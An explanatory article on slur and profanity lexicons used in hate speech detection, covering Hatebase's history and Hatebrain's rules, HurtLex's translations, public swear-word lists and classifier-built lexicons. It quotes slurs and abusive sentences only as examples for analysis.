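# Slur lexicons for hate speech detection: coverage, target labels and non-abusive uses of listed words

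## What is a slur lexicon, and what is it used for?

A slur lexicon is a list of words that people use to insult others for belonging to a group, such as an ethnicity, a religion or a gender. Many lists also include ordinary swear words, and some record each word's language, its meanings and the group it insults. Website operators use the lists to find and hide unwelcome text. Researchers use them to gather examples of abuse and to study software designed to recognise it.

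There is no standard slur lexicon. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compared nine well-known lexicons, which ranged from 233 to 8,478 entries. The best known is probably Hatebase, a multilingual database of slurs. In *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021) call it the most popular lexicon for detecting hate speech.

### Slurs, swear words and harmful speech

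A slur is a word that conventionally demeans people for belonging to a group, such as "broad", a mild, archaic insult for a woman. Profanity means swear words that name no particular group, such as "damn". A keyword is any slur or profanity on whichever list is in use.

Many rude words are not slurs. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) wanted a vocabulary of group slurs only, so they left out words like "asshole", which insult a person but not a group. They started with 11,310 English entries that Wiktionary's editors had marked as derogatory, vulgar or offensive. They kept 3,904, about a third, even though they defined groups broadly enough to include occupations and political affiliations.

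Those terms describe words, but the next three describe whole texts. Offensive language is language likely to offend, whatever the speaker intends. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of the field by Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), gives the example "This movie was a f\*cking piece of sh\*t". Abuse is language intended to insult or harm a person or group, such as "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here", an example from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025). Hate speech is abuse that attacks people because of a group identity. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech with a checklist, gives an example that contains no slur or swear word: "I hate Muslims. They are disgusting and backward."

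The difference between offensive and abusive language is easier to define than to apply. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, reviewed existing definitions and found that those of "offensive" focus on vocabulary and the hearer's feelings, while those of "abusive" imply that the speaker means harm. But software has only the text to work with, and Srba and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably infer a speaker's intentions from it. Members of the public who labelled one large dataset used "abusive" and "offensive" so interchangeably that the researchers merged the two labels.

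Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Kiritchenko and colleagues use "abusive" for anything that could offend, including plain obscenity. Liartis and colleagues use the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers pejorative language about a group as well as outright attacks on one. The numbers of "abusive" posts reported in two papers may therefore refer to different things.

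### What an entry contains

The shortest possible entry is the word itself. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-image company published for anyone to reuse, is a list of that kind. Liartis and colleagues went the other way and gave each word a description of all its meanings, a label for the group and a link to its dictionary page. Here is the difference for one word:

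| Field | Bare entry | Rich entry |
|---|---|---|
| Word | bitch | bitch |
| Language | – | English |
| Meanings | – | Demeaning word for a woman, or for a man to suggest weakness; a female dog; an affectionate term among some friends and in some LGBTQ+ communities |
| Target attribute | – | Gender; sexual orientation |
| Source | – | Wiktionary page |

The target attribute is the label for the characteristic a slur attacks. Hatebase's service description, *The Platform*, lists seven such characteristics: nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class.

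Recording a word's language and region prevents some mistakes. The Sentinel Project's *pilotfish with eggplant* (2019), a release note from one of the organisations behind Hatebase, points out that "broad" is also the Breton word for "nation". A program that matches only the spelling will flag a Breton speaker writing about nationhood. If the entry includes a language and the program can recognise Breton, it can skip the match. Hatebase also recorded where people had recently used a word, so that a company could search for the terms current among its own users.

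Some lists also include a severity field, which the entry above lacks. Caselli and colleagues used a dictionary that scores each word for offensiveness, and set a cut-off at 0.75, which left 861 terms. A forum that tolerates mild swearing could use a cut-off in the same way to limit its list to the most offensive words.

Some compilers list a word's senses separately. Franzese and colleagues' record for "snowflake" includes the ice crystal and a white-flowered European plant, both without a warning tag, and two senses tagged as derogatory slang: a person who believes they are unique, and a person who takes offence too easily. Their released lexicon covers 19 words with 117 senses, 73 of them neutral. They chose words with both harmless and hostile meanings, so the proportion can't be generalised to all slurs, but it gives some idea of how much information is lost when a lexicon lists only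 the words.

### What people do with the lists

The most direct use of a slur lexicon is word matching, in which a program flags any post that contains a listed word. One entrant in a 2019 contest to detect offensive tweets used a list of 563 words and labelled a tweet offensive if it contained any of them. Caselli and colleagues tried a similar method but first reduced every word to its stem, so that a plural in a tweet would match a singular on the list. A cruder program also matches listed words inside longer ones. IFTAS, a non-profit that advises the moderators of independent social networks, gives the example of "assistance" becoming "\*\*\*istance".

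The operator decides what happens after a match. IFTAS's guide mentions restricting the text, sending it to a human reviewer, and refusing a username at sign-up. Hatebase invited companies to download its vocabulary, store it on their own machines and check users' posts against it. Lexicons are attractive partly because anyone can see which word led the program to flag a post. Srba and colleagues think this matters most where a flag may lead to punishment, since the accused person then has something specific to dispute.

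Researchers use slur lists mainly as search terms, according to Kiritchenko and colleagues. Offensive language makes up less than 3% of social media posts, and hate speech even less, so labelling random posts by hand turns up few examples. Searching for posts that contain slurs turns up far more. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 hate speech datasets and found that researchers had searched by keyword or hashtag for 73 of them. The next most common methods were collecting comments from pages likely to attract hate (26 datasets) and following particular users (25). Many teams combined several methods.

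A list can also filter large amounts of text that nobody is going to read. Shutterstock uses its list to keep words out of search suggestions and recommendations, and its test for including a word is "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for a picture library, but it is quite different from whether a word is abusive, and a programmer who uses the list for another purpose also adopts its test. Others have used the same list to screen polls and place names on maps. On a much larger scale, developers of language models have used word lists to discard web pages before training.

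A list can also supply input to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts. A classifier needs each text represented as numbers, called features, which can include how many listed words a post contains and the average severity of those words. Caselli and colleagues computed this average for 13,240 tweets and found it was 0.25 for the offensive tweets and 0.06 for the rest. The difference is large enough to be informative, though some of the inoffensive tweets also contained slurs and swear words. A classifier can weigh such a number against other information from the text, whereas a plain word filter relies on the list alone.

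The remaining use is analyzing the mistakes of a detector, which is any system that labels text as abusive or not, from word matching to a language model. Researchers split the test posts into those with a keyword from the lexicon and those without, then examine the detector's mistakes in each group separately.

### Keywords against kinds of speech

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, did this with 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another list, No Swearing. They crossed the presence of a keyword with three kinds of speech:

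| | Abuse (including hate speech) | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one keyword** | Explicit abuse | Explicit offensive language | Non-abusive keyword use |
| **No keyword** | Implicit abuse | Implicit offensive language | (no special name) |

They define a text as explicit only if it contains "more than one keyword", but their counts put every post with at least one keyword in the top row, so one is enough in practice.

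"All [slur] should be shot", another example from *xList-Hate*, is explicit abuse. The remark about Muslims is implicit abuse, although it sounds blunt. IFTAS's guide gives an example of non-abusive keyword use: "I was walking down the street and someone called me a Slur". The speaker is reporting abuse, and a filter that hides the post silences the person who was abused.

"Explicit" and "implicit" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary English. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which proposed sorting abuse this way, based the distinction on whether a reader can recognise the abuse without knowing the context. By that standard, "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, and the 2025 taxonomy classes it that way. In the grid, it is implicit because it contains no keyword. Yin and Zubiaga acknowledge that their definition differs from the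 linguistic and social ones, but a computer can apply it to 100,000 posts without human judgement.

The test is also too broad. Caselli and colleagues, who marked offensive tweets by hand under much the same rule, counted "I'm sorry but damn she is hot af" as explicit because "af" abbreviates an offensive phrase. They added that "damn" would make the tweet offensive even without "af".

The list determines a text's row and human annotators determine its column, and either can change. Adding "snowflake" to the list would turn some implicit abuse into explicit abuse, and some weather reports into non-abusive keyword use. The complaint about the movie stays in the top row as long as its swear words are on the list, but one annotator may label it offensive and a more lenient one may label it normal.

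### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Suppose a forum receives ten posts, four abusive and six harmless, and checks them with a word filter. The filter flags the two abusive posts that contain slurs but misses the other two, a sneer about somebody's background and the remark about Muslims. It also flags three harmless posts: the account of being called a slur in the street, a concertgoer's comment that the band was "damn good", and the Breton post about the nation.

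| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Abusive** | 2 | 2 |
| **Harmless** | 3 | 3 |

The three harmless posts the filter flagged are false positives, and the two abusive posts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are abusive, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Recall is the share of abusive texts that the detector flags, here 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Judging a filter requires both precision and recall. A filter that flagged all ten posts would have perfect recall but a precision of 40%, no better than the filter above. One that flagged nothing would classify six of the ten posts correctly but catch none of the abusive ones.

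Editing the list usually improves either precision or recall and worsens the other, though not always. Deleting "damn" raises precision to 2 out of 4 without changing recall. Adding "Muslims" would catch one of the missed posts and raise recall to 75%, but the filter would then flag every mention of Muslims, including those by Muslims themselves. With simple matching, adding a word can never lower recall, but it can easily lower precision.

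Precision also depends on how common abuse is. If the forum had 60 harmless posts instead of six, and half of them still contained a listed word, the filter would flag 32 posts, of which two would be abusive. Precision would drop from 40% to about 6%, while recall would stay the same. Researchers often collect test posts by searching for slurs, so the precision they measure may be much higher than a moderator would see on ordinary traffic.

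The grid shows which mistakes a detector that only matches words will make. Its false negatives are all implicit abuse. Its false positives are non-abusive uses of keywords and, if the operator wants to detect only abuse, explicit offensive language. A trained classifier's mistakes are less predictable, because it can miss an explicit attack or flag a post that contains no keyword.

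## How did Hatebase collect and verify its words?

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works to prevent genocide, launched Hatebase in March 2013 with Timothy Quinn, a volunteer programmer, to get early warning of mass violence. The Sentinel Project's *Introducing Hatebase* (2013) explains that there is very little early data for predicting genocides because they are rare and their organisers are often good at hiding the evidence. The organisation had just sent staff to Kenya to watch for trouble around a disputed presidential election. Hatebase was meant to add evidence from the words people in such places were using about each other.

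Quinn's model case was Rwanda. He told Maclean's, in *An NGO hopes tracking hateful tweets can flag mounting ethnic conflict* (2013), that Rwandan radio in the 1990s called Tutsis "inyenzi", or cockroaches, and that use of the word peaked just before the mass killings began. If it happened again, the word would probably spike on social media too, and aid organisations would have some time to act. For example, if Hatebase detected rising hostility between the Orma and Pokomo peoples of Kenya, it could alert local officials and charities, who could then campaign against the false rumours behind the killings there. But those rumours spread largely by text message, which Hatebase couldn't read, so the example stayed hypothetical.

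The database had two parts, a vocabulary of slurs and a log of "sightings", each recording that somebody used a listed word at a known time and place. The Sentinel Project compared the vocabulary to a map and the sightings to live traffic on it. For early warning, the trend matters more than any one sighting. Quinn (2019), in *Monitoring hate speech as a law enforcement tool*, wrote that a single data point reveals little about its local context, but that a trend can be meaningful when compared with real events.

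The founders knew that a word list would miss some hate speech. In their launch post, they gave the example "their days are numbered", a threat that contains no slur, and noted that an innocent word like "cockroaches" can take on a sinister meaning in one country. Hatebase later described vocabulary as "low-hanging fruit" and postponed the analysis of context.

### The test for a new word

Anyone could propose a word through a website that worked much like Wikipedia. Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* defines hate speech as any term which "broadly categorizes a specific group of people" by malignant or subjective attributes. Hatebase therefore used "hate speech" for individual words, whereas most researchers use it for whole texts. A proposed word also had to be in common use, so a word a contributor had heard once in a television drama did not qualify.

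Contributors who were unsure could work through four questions, which Global Voices' *Say What?!* reproduced in December 2013:

1. Does the word refer to a specific group, or is it a general insult?
2. Could somebody use it with malicious intent?
3. Do objective third-party sources online support the entry?
4. If a program monitoring Twitter for hate speech found the word in a random tweet, could that mean anything?

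A general insult, or a "no" to any of the other questions, meant that the word probably didn't belong.

The question about groups excludes "asshole" but allows "bimbo", which insults women. The question about malice excludes very little, because people can use almost any name for a group maliciously. Only the Twitter question concerns how informative a word is, and it requires only that a match could "potentially" mean something. A word could pass all four questions even if nearly everyone who used it meant no harm.

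Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, found "India" listed as a slur in Hatebase, although people almost always use the word for the country. They removed it and other words like it before using the list. Their software looked for new slurs by finding words used in similar ways to the listed ones, so "India" would have led it to other countries' names.

### Volunteers and citations

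Hatebase asked contributors for evidence. Its *What's a valid citation?* accepts a blog post from a trusted source but rules out Twitter searches and Urban Dictionary, where anyone can post a definition. A Twitter search can show that people type a word but doesn't establish its meaning. Because volunteers wrote the entries, Hatebase also preferred at least one source that volunteers had not written.

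The volunteers worked through a scheme called the Citizen Linguist Lab and did not need to be experts. Raashi Saxena, Hatebase's coordinator, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that they could enter a word with its context, categorize it, add a citation or a note on its origin, and rate how offensive it was. The ratings helped because a word may offend only one community or only people in one part of the world.

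Hatebase had few of these volunteers. In FIPP's *Hatebase's Timothy Quinn on the rise of hate speech*, an interview ahead of a March 2020 conference, Quinn said there were more than 70 for a vocabulary in nearly 100 languages, which is less than one per language on average. Charities working in various regions also supplied words. Hatebase's *FAQs* mention entries that were "frozen", "disabled" or impossible to create, which suggests that administrators could overrule the volunteers.

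These checks could confirm that an outside source recognised a word as an insult for a group, but they did not measure how often people used it as one, which is what the operator of a word filter most needs to know.

### What an entry recorded

Over the years, Hatebase's entries came to include the following fields:

| Field | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Word and language | The spelling, and the language in which the word is a slur |
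| Meaning | A short definition; for "ghey", a deliberate misspelling of "gay" that mocks gay people and evades filters |
| Category | The characteristic under attack, such as ethnicity or gender |
| Offensiveness | A human rating, from mildly offensive ("bimbo") to extremely offensive (the n-word) |
| Region | Places where people used the word |
| Citation | Outside evidence for the entry |
| Related forms | Variants and, from late 2018, plurals and transliterations |
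| Targeted group | The particular group the word insults (from late 2018) |

A word's category is easy to confuse with the group it targets. For "bog trotter", an insult for an Irish person, the category might be nationality or ethnicity, while the targeted group would be Irish people. The category alone doesn't distinguish anti-Irish slurs from anti-Polish ones.

*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) lists eight category labels: "archaic" and the seven characteristics in Hatebase's own description. "Archaic" describes a word's age, not its target, so any count of slurs by target attribute has to exclude it. Other researchers have since used the remaining seven to break down datasets and detectors' mistakes by target.

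Hatebase's published definition of hate speech names six of those characteristics but leaves out gender. The definition was still loose enough to admit insults for women. According to Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*, a reprint of a story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, an unpublished Hatebase page for Canada showed gay people and women as the most-targeted groups.

### What counted as a sighting

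At first, all sightings came from website users, who could report a slur they had received, overheard or used. Hatebase's *What does it mean to have "overheard" hate speech* recommends counting a slur in a live radio broadcast but not one in a Quentin Tarantino film. The broadcast is evidence of how somebody is talking now in a particular place, while the film is scripted and people may watch it anywhere for decades.

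In mid-2013 the Sentinel Project began collecting sightings automatically from Twitter, which required a stricter definition of a sighting. A tweet counted if its author used a listed word in the sense that Hatebase recorded, whatever the author's intention. The Sentinel Project illustrated the rule with "bog trotter". The term counted whether an outsider used it to insult an Irish person or an Irish person used it affectionately to an Irish friend. It did not count if a researcher was discussing the term or if someone used an unrelated word with the same spelling.

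If we compare the rule with the definition of abuse, the two come apart in both directions:

| What someone posts | Valid sighting? | Abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider calls an Irish person a "bog trotter" as an insult | Yes | Yes |
| An Irish person jokingly calls an Irish friend a "bog trotter" | Yes | No |
| A researcher discusses the term "bog trotter" | No | No |
| Someone attacks Irish people without using a listed word | No | Yes |

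Sightings therefore measure how often people use a word in its listed sense. A researcher who treats them as a count of hateful posts will include some friendly conversation and miss all implicit abuse.

The Sentinel Project counted friendly uses because they show that a community tolerates the word. Tolerance is worth tracking if the worry is that contempt for a group is becoming normal. The reasoning seems weaker for in-group use, since Irish friends teasing each other with such a word reveal little about how their neighbours regard them.

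The rule was also a retreat from an earlier goal. In May 2013 Quinn had told Maclean's that hate is about intent, not vocabulary, and the magazine described the lasting challenge as teaching the software to tell a friendly use of the n-word from a hostile one. The rule the Sentinel Project described that July counted both uses, so the software didn't need to distinguish them.

Hatebase warned researchers comparing sightings between countries to correct for how quickly it was collecting data and how many people in a region were online. Otherwise, a country's total could rise simply because more of its people had joined Twitter.

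### How Hatebrain sorted tweets in 2013

The automatic system had two programs. HateBot fetched tweets containing listed words and, where possible, identified where each tweet came from. Hatebrain then classified each tweet whose origin was identified as a sighting or not.

Fewer than 5% of tweets carried coordinates, but many users named a place in their profile. HateBot used that place, on the assumption that people mostly tweet from home. It first checked whether a human had already interpreted the same text, such as by matching "Tronto" to Toronto, and reused the answer if so. It then tried misspelled and local names of countries, cities with more than 300,000 people, and North American telephone area codes. Finally, it sent whatever it had to Google Maps, and recorded only the country if it couldn't find the town. This process located 42% of the tweets.

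Hatebrain then applied its rules in a fixed order. It first discarded tweets in which "define", "spell" or "the phrase" came just before the listed word, because the author was probably discussing the word.

Hatebrain then applied the vocabulary rules, which captured certain words without further checks. The Sentinel Project considered the n-word unambiguous everywhere and other words unambiguous only in particular countries. For example, it treated "bogan", an insult for an uncultured person, as unambiguous in Australia and New Zealand. Because deletion came first, Hatebrain would discard a tweet from Sydney asking how to "spell bogan" but capture one that called somebody a bogan.

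Everything else went through the capture rules, which looked for signs that the author meant the listed sense:

- insults and aggressive words, such as "idiot" or "shut up"
- xenophobic phrases, such as "go back" or "illegal"
- phrases aimed at a person, such as "you're a"
- a word's record, if Hatebrain had captured it nine times for every time it had deleted it
- an author's record, if the same person had used hate speech before

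If the tests didn't settle the matter, the tweet went to a human moderator. Hatebrain settled 37% of the located tweets by itself.

These rules are simple enough that they are easy to inspect and their likely errors are easy to see. For example, someone might tweet that a stranger called them the n-word, and spell the word out. The tweet contains none of the published deletion phrases, so the vocabulary rule would log it as a sighting unless some other deletion rule applied. The rules based on past record can also compound errors, because each capture makes another capture of the same word or author more likely, even if the earlier decision was wrong.

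HateBot was collecting about 7,500 tweets a day. The percentages work out as follows:

| Stage | Tweets a day |
|---|---|
| Contain a listed word | 7,500 |
| HateBot finds a location (42%) | 3,150 |
| Hatebrain decides alone (37% of the located tweets) | about 1,166 |
| Hatebrain captures as sightings (two in three) | about 777 |
| Hatebrain deletes (one in three) | about 389 |

The system handled about 15% of incoming tweets without any human help (0.42 × 0.37 ≈ 0.155). The Sentinel Project assumed about two captures for every deletion and rounded the result to 750 sightings a day, or nearly 300,000 a year.

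The 37% is the share of tweets that Hatebrain decided, whether correctly or not. On accuracy, the Sentinel Project reported only "a small number of false positives", some of which its moderators missed. Hatebrain left nearly 2,000 located tweets a day for the moderators, who would need about five and a half hours to review them at ten seconds each.

Hatebase gained sightings more slowly than forecast. At 750 a day, it would have added more than 100,000 between July and December 2013, but Global Voices reported a total of 60,000 that December, including those users had entered by hand. By October 2018 the total was a little over 650,000, an average of under 10,000 a month since the launch, which was less than half the forecast rate.

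### The rebuild of 2018–19

The Sentinel Project relaunched Hatebase at the end of 2018 with the new fields and a rewritten Hatebrain. The old version had classified tweets as hate speech or not, or referred them to a human. The new one gave any text a probability of containing "language used in a hate speech context", with a very short explanation of the rules behind it. Each rule had its own weight, so an inflammatory adjective before a listed word raised the probability by a different amount than a phrase like "she's a". Customers could also submit their own users' posts for scoring.

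False matches across languages, like the one with the Breton "broad", had kept part of the vocabulary out of automatic analysis. Hatebrain now tried to identify the language of a text first. The Sentinel Project found this generally accurate above 50 characters, so very short posts remained a problem. Hatebrain also recorded where earlier sightings of a word had proved valid, and gave more weight to new matches from the same regions.

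It also had a second list, of terms that tend to accompany slurs. The Sentinel Project called them "pilotfish", after the small fish that swim alongside sharks. Most were generic insults such as "asshole", which failed the test for the main vocabulary but could still serve as evidence that a nearby word was a slur. The next largest groups were xenophobic references, including "handouts", "termite" and white-supremacist slogans, and then emojis with a racist or sexual double meaning. Hatebrain could also undo simple disguises that replace letters with digits, as in "l33t".

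The new probability differs from the chance that a post is abusive, because the Sentinel Project chose its pilotfish for accompanying hate speech more often than they accompany *homonyms*, harmless words spelled like slurs. These clues help to distinguish the English "broad" from the Breton one, but are less help in distinguishing an insult from a joke between friends, particularly friends who swear at each other.

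By 2019 Hatebase was taking in tens of thousands of items a day and turning about 10% of them into sightings, about the same share as in 2013 (750 out of 7,500). The two systems may have counted their intake differently, but most of the increase in sightings seems to have come from collecting more text rather than keeping a larger share of it. By then the Sentinel Project considered capacity a bigger problem than false positives.

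### Growth and new customers

The published totals are patchy, but they show when Hatebase grew:

| Date | Terms | Languages | Sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | – | – | 60,000 |
| October 2018 | over 1,100 | 90 | over 650,000 |
| 2019, after the rebuild | – | – | 738,000 |
| Undated, after August 2019 | over 3,600 | 97 | over 1 million |
| 2022 | – | over 95 | about 1 million |

In October 2018, Hatebase had few terms for most of its languages. The Sentinel Project acknowledged that month that over 60% of the terms were English and about 8% Spanish. That would leave roughly 350 terms for the other 88 languages, or about four each. English words were the easiest to gather because English was the team's working language, and the organisation appealed for native speakers of 25 priority languages to help correct the imbalance. The vocabulary then more than tripled, but the newer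 figure is not broken down by language.

Quinn wrote in 2019 that Hatebase's sightings covered more than 180 countries but came mainly from North America. The early system had tested for North American area codes and relied on rules that worked best in English, which probably contributed to the imbalance.

The total number of sightings barely changed between the undated CBC story and Saxena's 2022 interview. Either Hatebase had sharply slowed its collection or Saxena was using an old round number.

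By then, Hatebase had customers whose work had little to do with genocide. Quinn told FIPP that police forces wanted to reduce violence in at-risk neighbourhoods, and that social networks wanted to remove content that drove away users and advertisers. CBC reported that TikTok licensed the software and more than 275 universities and colleges used the data for research. Hatebase let clients decide what to do about a match. It preferred answering hateful speech to censoring it, but accepted that private companies could police their own sites.

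The rule on in-group use mattered more after this change of customers. Some friendly uses of a slur add noise to a genocide monitor's chart, but the trend may still be informative. If a social network deletes posts on the same basis, each friendly use becomes a false positive that removes someone's post. Cara Zwibel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told CBC that somebody has to look at the context of a word before deciding whether to take the post down.

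### Retirement, and the studies that still use it

The organisation retired Hatebase in 2022 to concentrate on other work. Hatebase announced that it had deleted its users' data and withdrawn support for the API, through which other programs downloaded words and sightings. The website stayed up "for the time being" as a browsable archive. In the interview published that year, Saxena still expected Hatebrain to begin analysing more of the text around each word soon, so the decision may have come quickly. Hatebase's *What other hate speech data sources are available?* now directs visitors to other lists.

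Researchers have continued to use Hatebase, but reports of its size differ. Franzese and colleagues consulted the site in October 2025, three years after its retirement, and counted 2,589 entries. Ali and colleagues give 1,565 entries, Yin and Zubiaga worked with 1,532 slurs, and the CBC story reported more than 3,600 terms. Some of these totals may cover only English, and the researchers may have copied the list at different times. Two papers that cite Hatebase may therefore have used quite different lists, and a reader can compare their results only if each gives the date, the languages and the number of entries, or preferably publishes the words.

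Anyone can still check in the archive whether Hatebase listed a particular word. But the scoring service is no longer available, so nobody can run Hatebrain on new posts to test its probabilities or repeat an experiment that relied on them.

Hatebase's vocabulary is a reasonable match for tweets from 2018, since volunteers were compiling it at about that time. It is a poor match for posts from 2026 because it lacks any slurs coined, and any insulting senses old words have gained, since it was retired. A low count of Hatebase terms in recent posts could therefore mean that people are using fewer slurs, or only that they are using newer ones. Before the list was retired, researchers also used its words to collect datasets that are still in circulation.

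## How are other slur and profanity lists made?

Hatebase added proposed words one at a time. Other lists started from a linguist's dictionary, a company's filter, a classifier, a group of activists or a language model. Each method produces different kinds of mistakes. For example, translating a dictionary by machine produces nonsense phrases, while the main problem with asking a dozen people for words is that they miss some.

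### HurtLex, a translated dictionary

HurtLex is a multilingual lexicon that grew out of *Le parole per ferire* ("words to hurt"), which the Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled in 2016 for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and racism. De Mauro wanted more than slurs and swear words. He also included words that carry a stereotype, and neutral words that people turn into insults, often by metaphor. Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, report how his words divide among 17 categories:

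| Group | Categories, with their share of the Italian entries |
|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | Ethnic slurs (3.9%), places and their inhabitants (0.8%), occupations (7.5%), physical disabilities (2.1%), cognitive disabilities (6.0%), moral and behavioural defects (7.0%), social and economic disadvantage (1.5%) |
| Other hate words and slurs | Plants (1.5%), animals (9.9%), male genitalia (7.1%), female genitalia (2.8%), prostitution (5.0%), homosexuality (2.8%) |
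| Other insults | General derogatory words (26.7%), descriptive words with possible negative connotations (7.3%), crime and immoral behaviour (3.3%), the seven deadly sins (4.8%) |

Many of these categories describe the literal meaning an insult draws on, not the group it attacks. A word for "pig" is an animal word whether it is aimed at a police officer or a Muslim. Ethnic slurs make up less than 4% of the entries, and religion has no category of its own. A few categories, such as homosexuality and the two for disabilities, come close to target attributes, but the scheme as a whole can't replace them.

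Bassignana and colleagues started with 1,138 entries. They reduced these to 1,072 by merging duplicate entries for words that De Mauro had listed in several categories and dropping ten words that belonged to idioms, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears". They then extended the list to other languages with BabelNet, a combined dictionary and encyclopedia that links each meaning of a word to the words for that meaning in other languages.

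BabelNet works through meanings, so the researchers had to decide which meanings of each word to translate. For *finocchio*, they marked the Rome metro station as not offensive, the vegetable fennel as neutral and the insult for a gay man as offensive. On a sample of 200 meanings, two experts agreed 87.6% of the time.

The researchers then split "neutral" into harmless meanings that people use as insults and meanings with a bad association, such as the main sense of "criminal". With these finer labels, two other experts agreed on only 61% of the items. They disagreed most often about whether a harmless meaning had any connection to an insult.

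Based on that judgement, the researchers discarded the "not offensive" meanings and produced two versions of the list in 53 languages. The conservative version contains only translations of offensive meanings. The inclusive version adds the two in-between classes, so it should contain the word for fennel in any language BabelNet covers, whether or not its speakers use the word as an insult.

Even in Italian, the lexicon's scope is so broad that a filter built on its crime category would flag a lot of ordinary argument about crime. Bassignana and colleagues searched 6,008 tweets about immigration and ethnic minorities and found a word from that category in 45% of them, but an ethnic slur in only 7%. "Terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" were much rarer in more hateful or aggressive tweets.

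Users can avoid some of this by choosing which categories to use. A Turin team did so in a 2018 contest to detect misogyny in tweets and found the words for prostitution, genitalia and disabilities the most informative. Its classifier came first at identifying misogynous tweets in both English and Spanish.

### What native speakers found in the translations

The University of Turin distributes HurtLex through GitHub, and linguists in two countries have since checked the version in their own language.

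For *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words* (2022), Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues went through the Greek entries by hand. They found 384 English or French words, about 194 meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and 298 extra forms of words already on the list. They also removed words that none of them considered offensive, including "mozzarella". Four linguistics students then judged the remaining entries, and the team kept only those that all four accepted.

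In *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, Osenova (2024) found the entries "apple parquet", "tomahawk business" and "with the exception of" in the Bulgarian list. Other entries were real expressions with no obvious insulting use, such as "business owner" and "plant biotechnologies". She marked unsuitable words as irrelevant instead of deleting them, because many words can offend in the right context, as when "professor" is used sarcastically for a know-all.

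| | Greek | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in HurtLex | 3,114 | 2,865 |
| Left after the first clean-up | 2,143 | 1,370 |
| Accepted as offensive | 737 (24%) | 817 so far (29%) |

These percentages don't measure translation accuracy, because some of the Bulgarian deletions were duplicates that differed only in a capital letter or a word ending, and the Greek rule excluded any word that only three of the four students found offensive. But the unchecked Greek list did include a word for cheese, which would have brought irrelevant results into a researcher's search.

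Even after cleaning, Stamou and colleagues' categories of offensive words include the ordinary Greek words for "Jew", "homosexual" and "lesbian". People do use these as insults, and the team labelled 289 of its 737 words as offensive only in some contexts. A filter that ignores that label will also flag people who are describing themselves. The team's make-up may have partly influenced these choices, as all its members were women with a middle to high level of education and none belonged to a marginalised group.

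### Public lists of swear words

A much quicker method is to write down offensive words and publish the file. Shutterstock's Dirty Words list is the best-known example. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used lists for filtering toxic language. Its entries have no labels, so a programmer can't tell from the list which words are abusive and which are only sexual terms that a picture library would want to filter out.

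No Swearing and Google Profanity cover general profanity. Yin and Zubiaga took their swear words from No Swearing, and Google Profanity has 442 entries. Weaponized Word covers newer material. Franzese and colleagues counted 233 entries on its website and describe them as modern online slurs, loaded political labels and dog whistles (coded phrases that sympathetic readers recognise).

Such lists often perform poorly in abuse detectors. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, suspect this is because the lists weren't compiled for that task. They also found many ambiguous entries in lists more closely related to the task. A list of Wiktionary's derogatory terms and a list from earlier research on offensive language together contained "bag", "Tim" and "yellow", and Hatebase contained "pancake" and "Pepsi". People have presumably used each of these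 words as an insult, but a list with no further information doesn't distinguish "pancake" from the n-word.

### Training a classifier to find abusive words

Wiegand and colleagues wanted a longer list without asking people to rate every word. They assumed that abusive words are a subset of negative words, so software would only have to separate the abusive words from other negative words.

To get examples to learn from, the researchers first took 500 negative nouns, 500 verbs and 500 adjectives from an existing lexicon of opinion words. That lexicon lacked some of the most obvious abusive words, so they added 150 from other lists. Five native English speakers judged each word, and the researchers counted it as abusive only if at least four said it was.

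Of the 1,650 words, 551 (33%) were abusive. The 150 additions raised the share from about 27% among the original 1,500. Nouns were the most likely to be abusive (45%), followed by adjectives (34%) and verbs (18%).

The researchers then looked for clues that a classifier could use. One was how negative a word is. Raters found 32% of strongly negative words abusive, but only 14% of weakly negative ones. Another was whether a word expresses the speaker's own judgement, as "ugly" does, or the feelings of somebody mentioned in the sentence, as "disappointed" does. About a third of the words that express the speaker's judgement were abusive, compared with a tenth of the others.

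They also searched for nouns that follow phrases like "called me a". In general web text, the most frequent results included "name", "hero" and "saint". On Twitter, the ten most frequent were all insults. Dictionary definitions and usage tags, such as "derogatory", helped too.

With all these clues, the classifier reached 83% precision and 80% recall, averaged over abusive and non-abusive words. Learning the words from a large set of posts that people had labelled as abusive or not gave 67% precision and 65% recall, probably because most of the words in an abusive post are not abusive.

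To expand the list, one classifier picked out the negative words in Wiktionary, and the other picked out 2,989 of those as abusive, more than five times as many as the raters had judged abusive. The scores above were measured on the rated words. Wiktionary contains a different mix of words, so the share of mistakes in the longer list could be higher or lower than those scores suggest.

The method may also miss slurs that have a neutral ordinary meaning, such as "snowflake", because they can fail the test for negative words and never reach the test for abusive ones.

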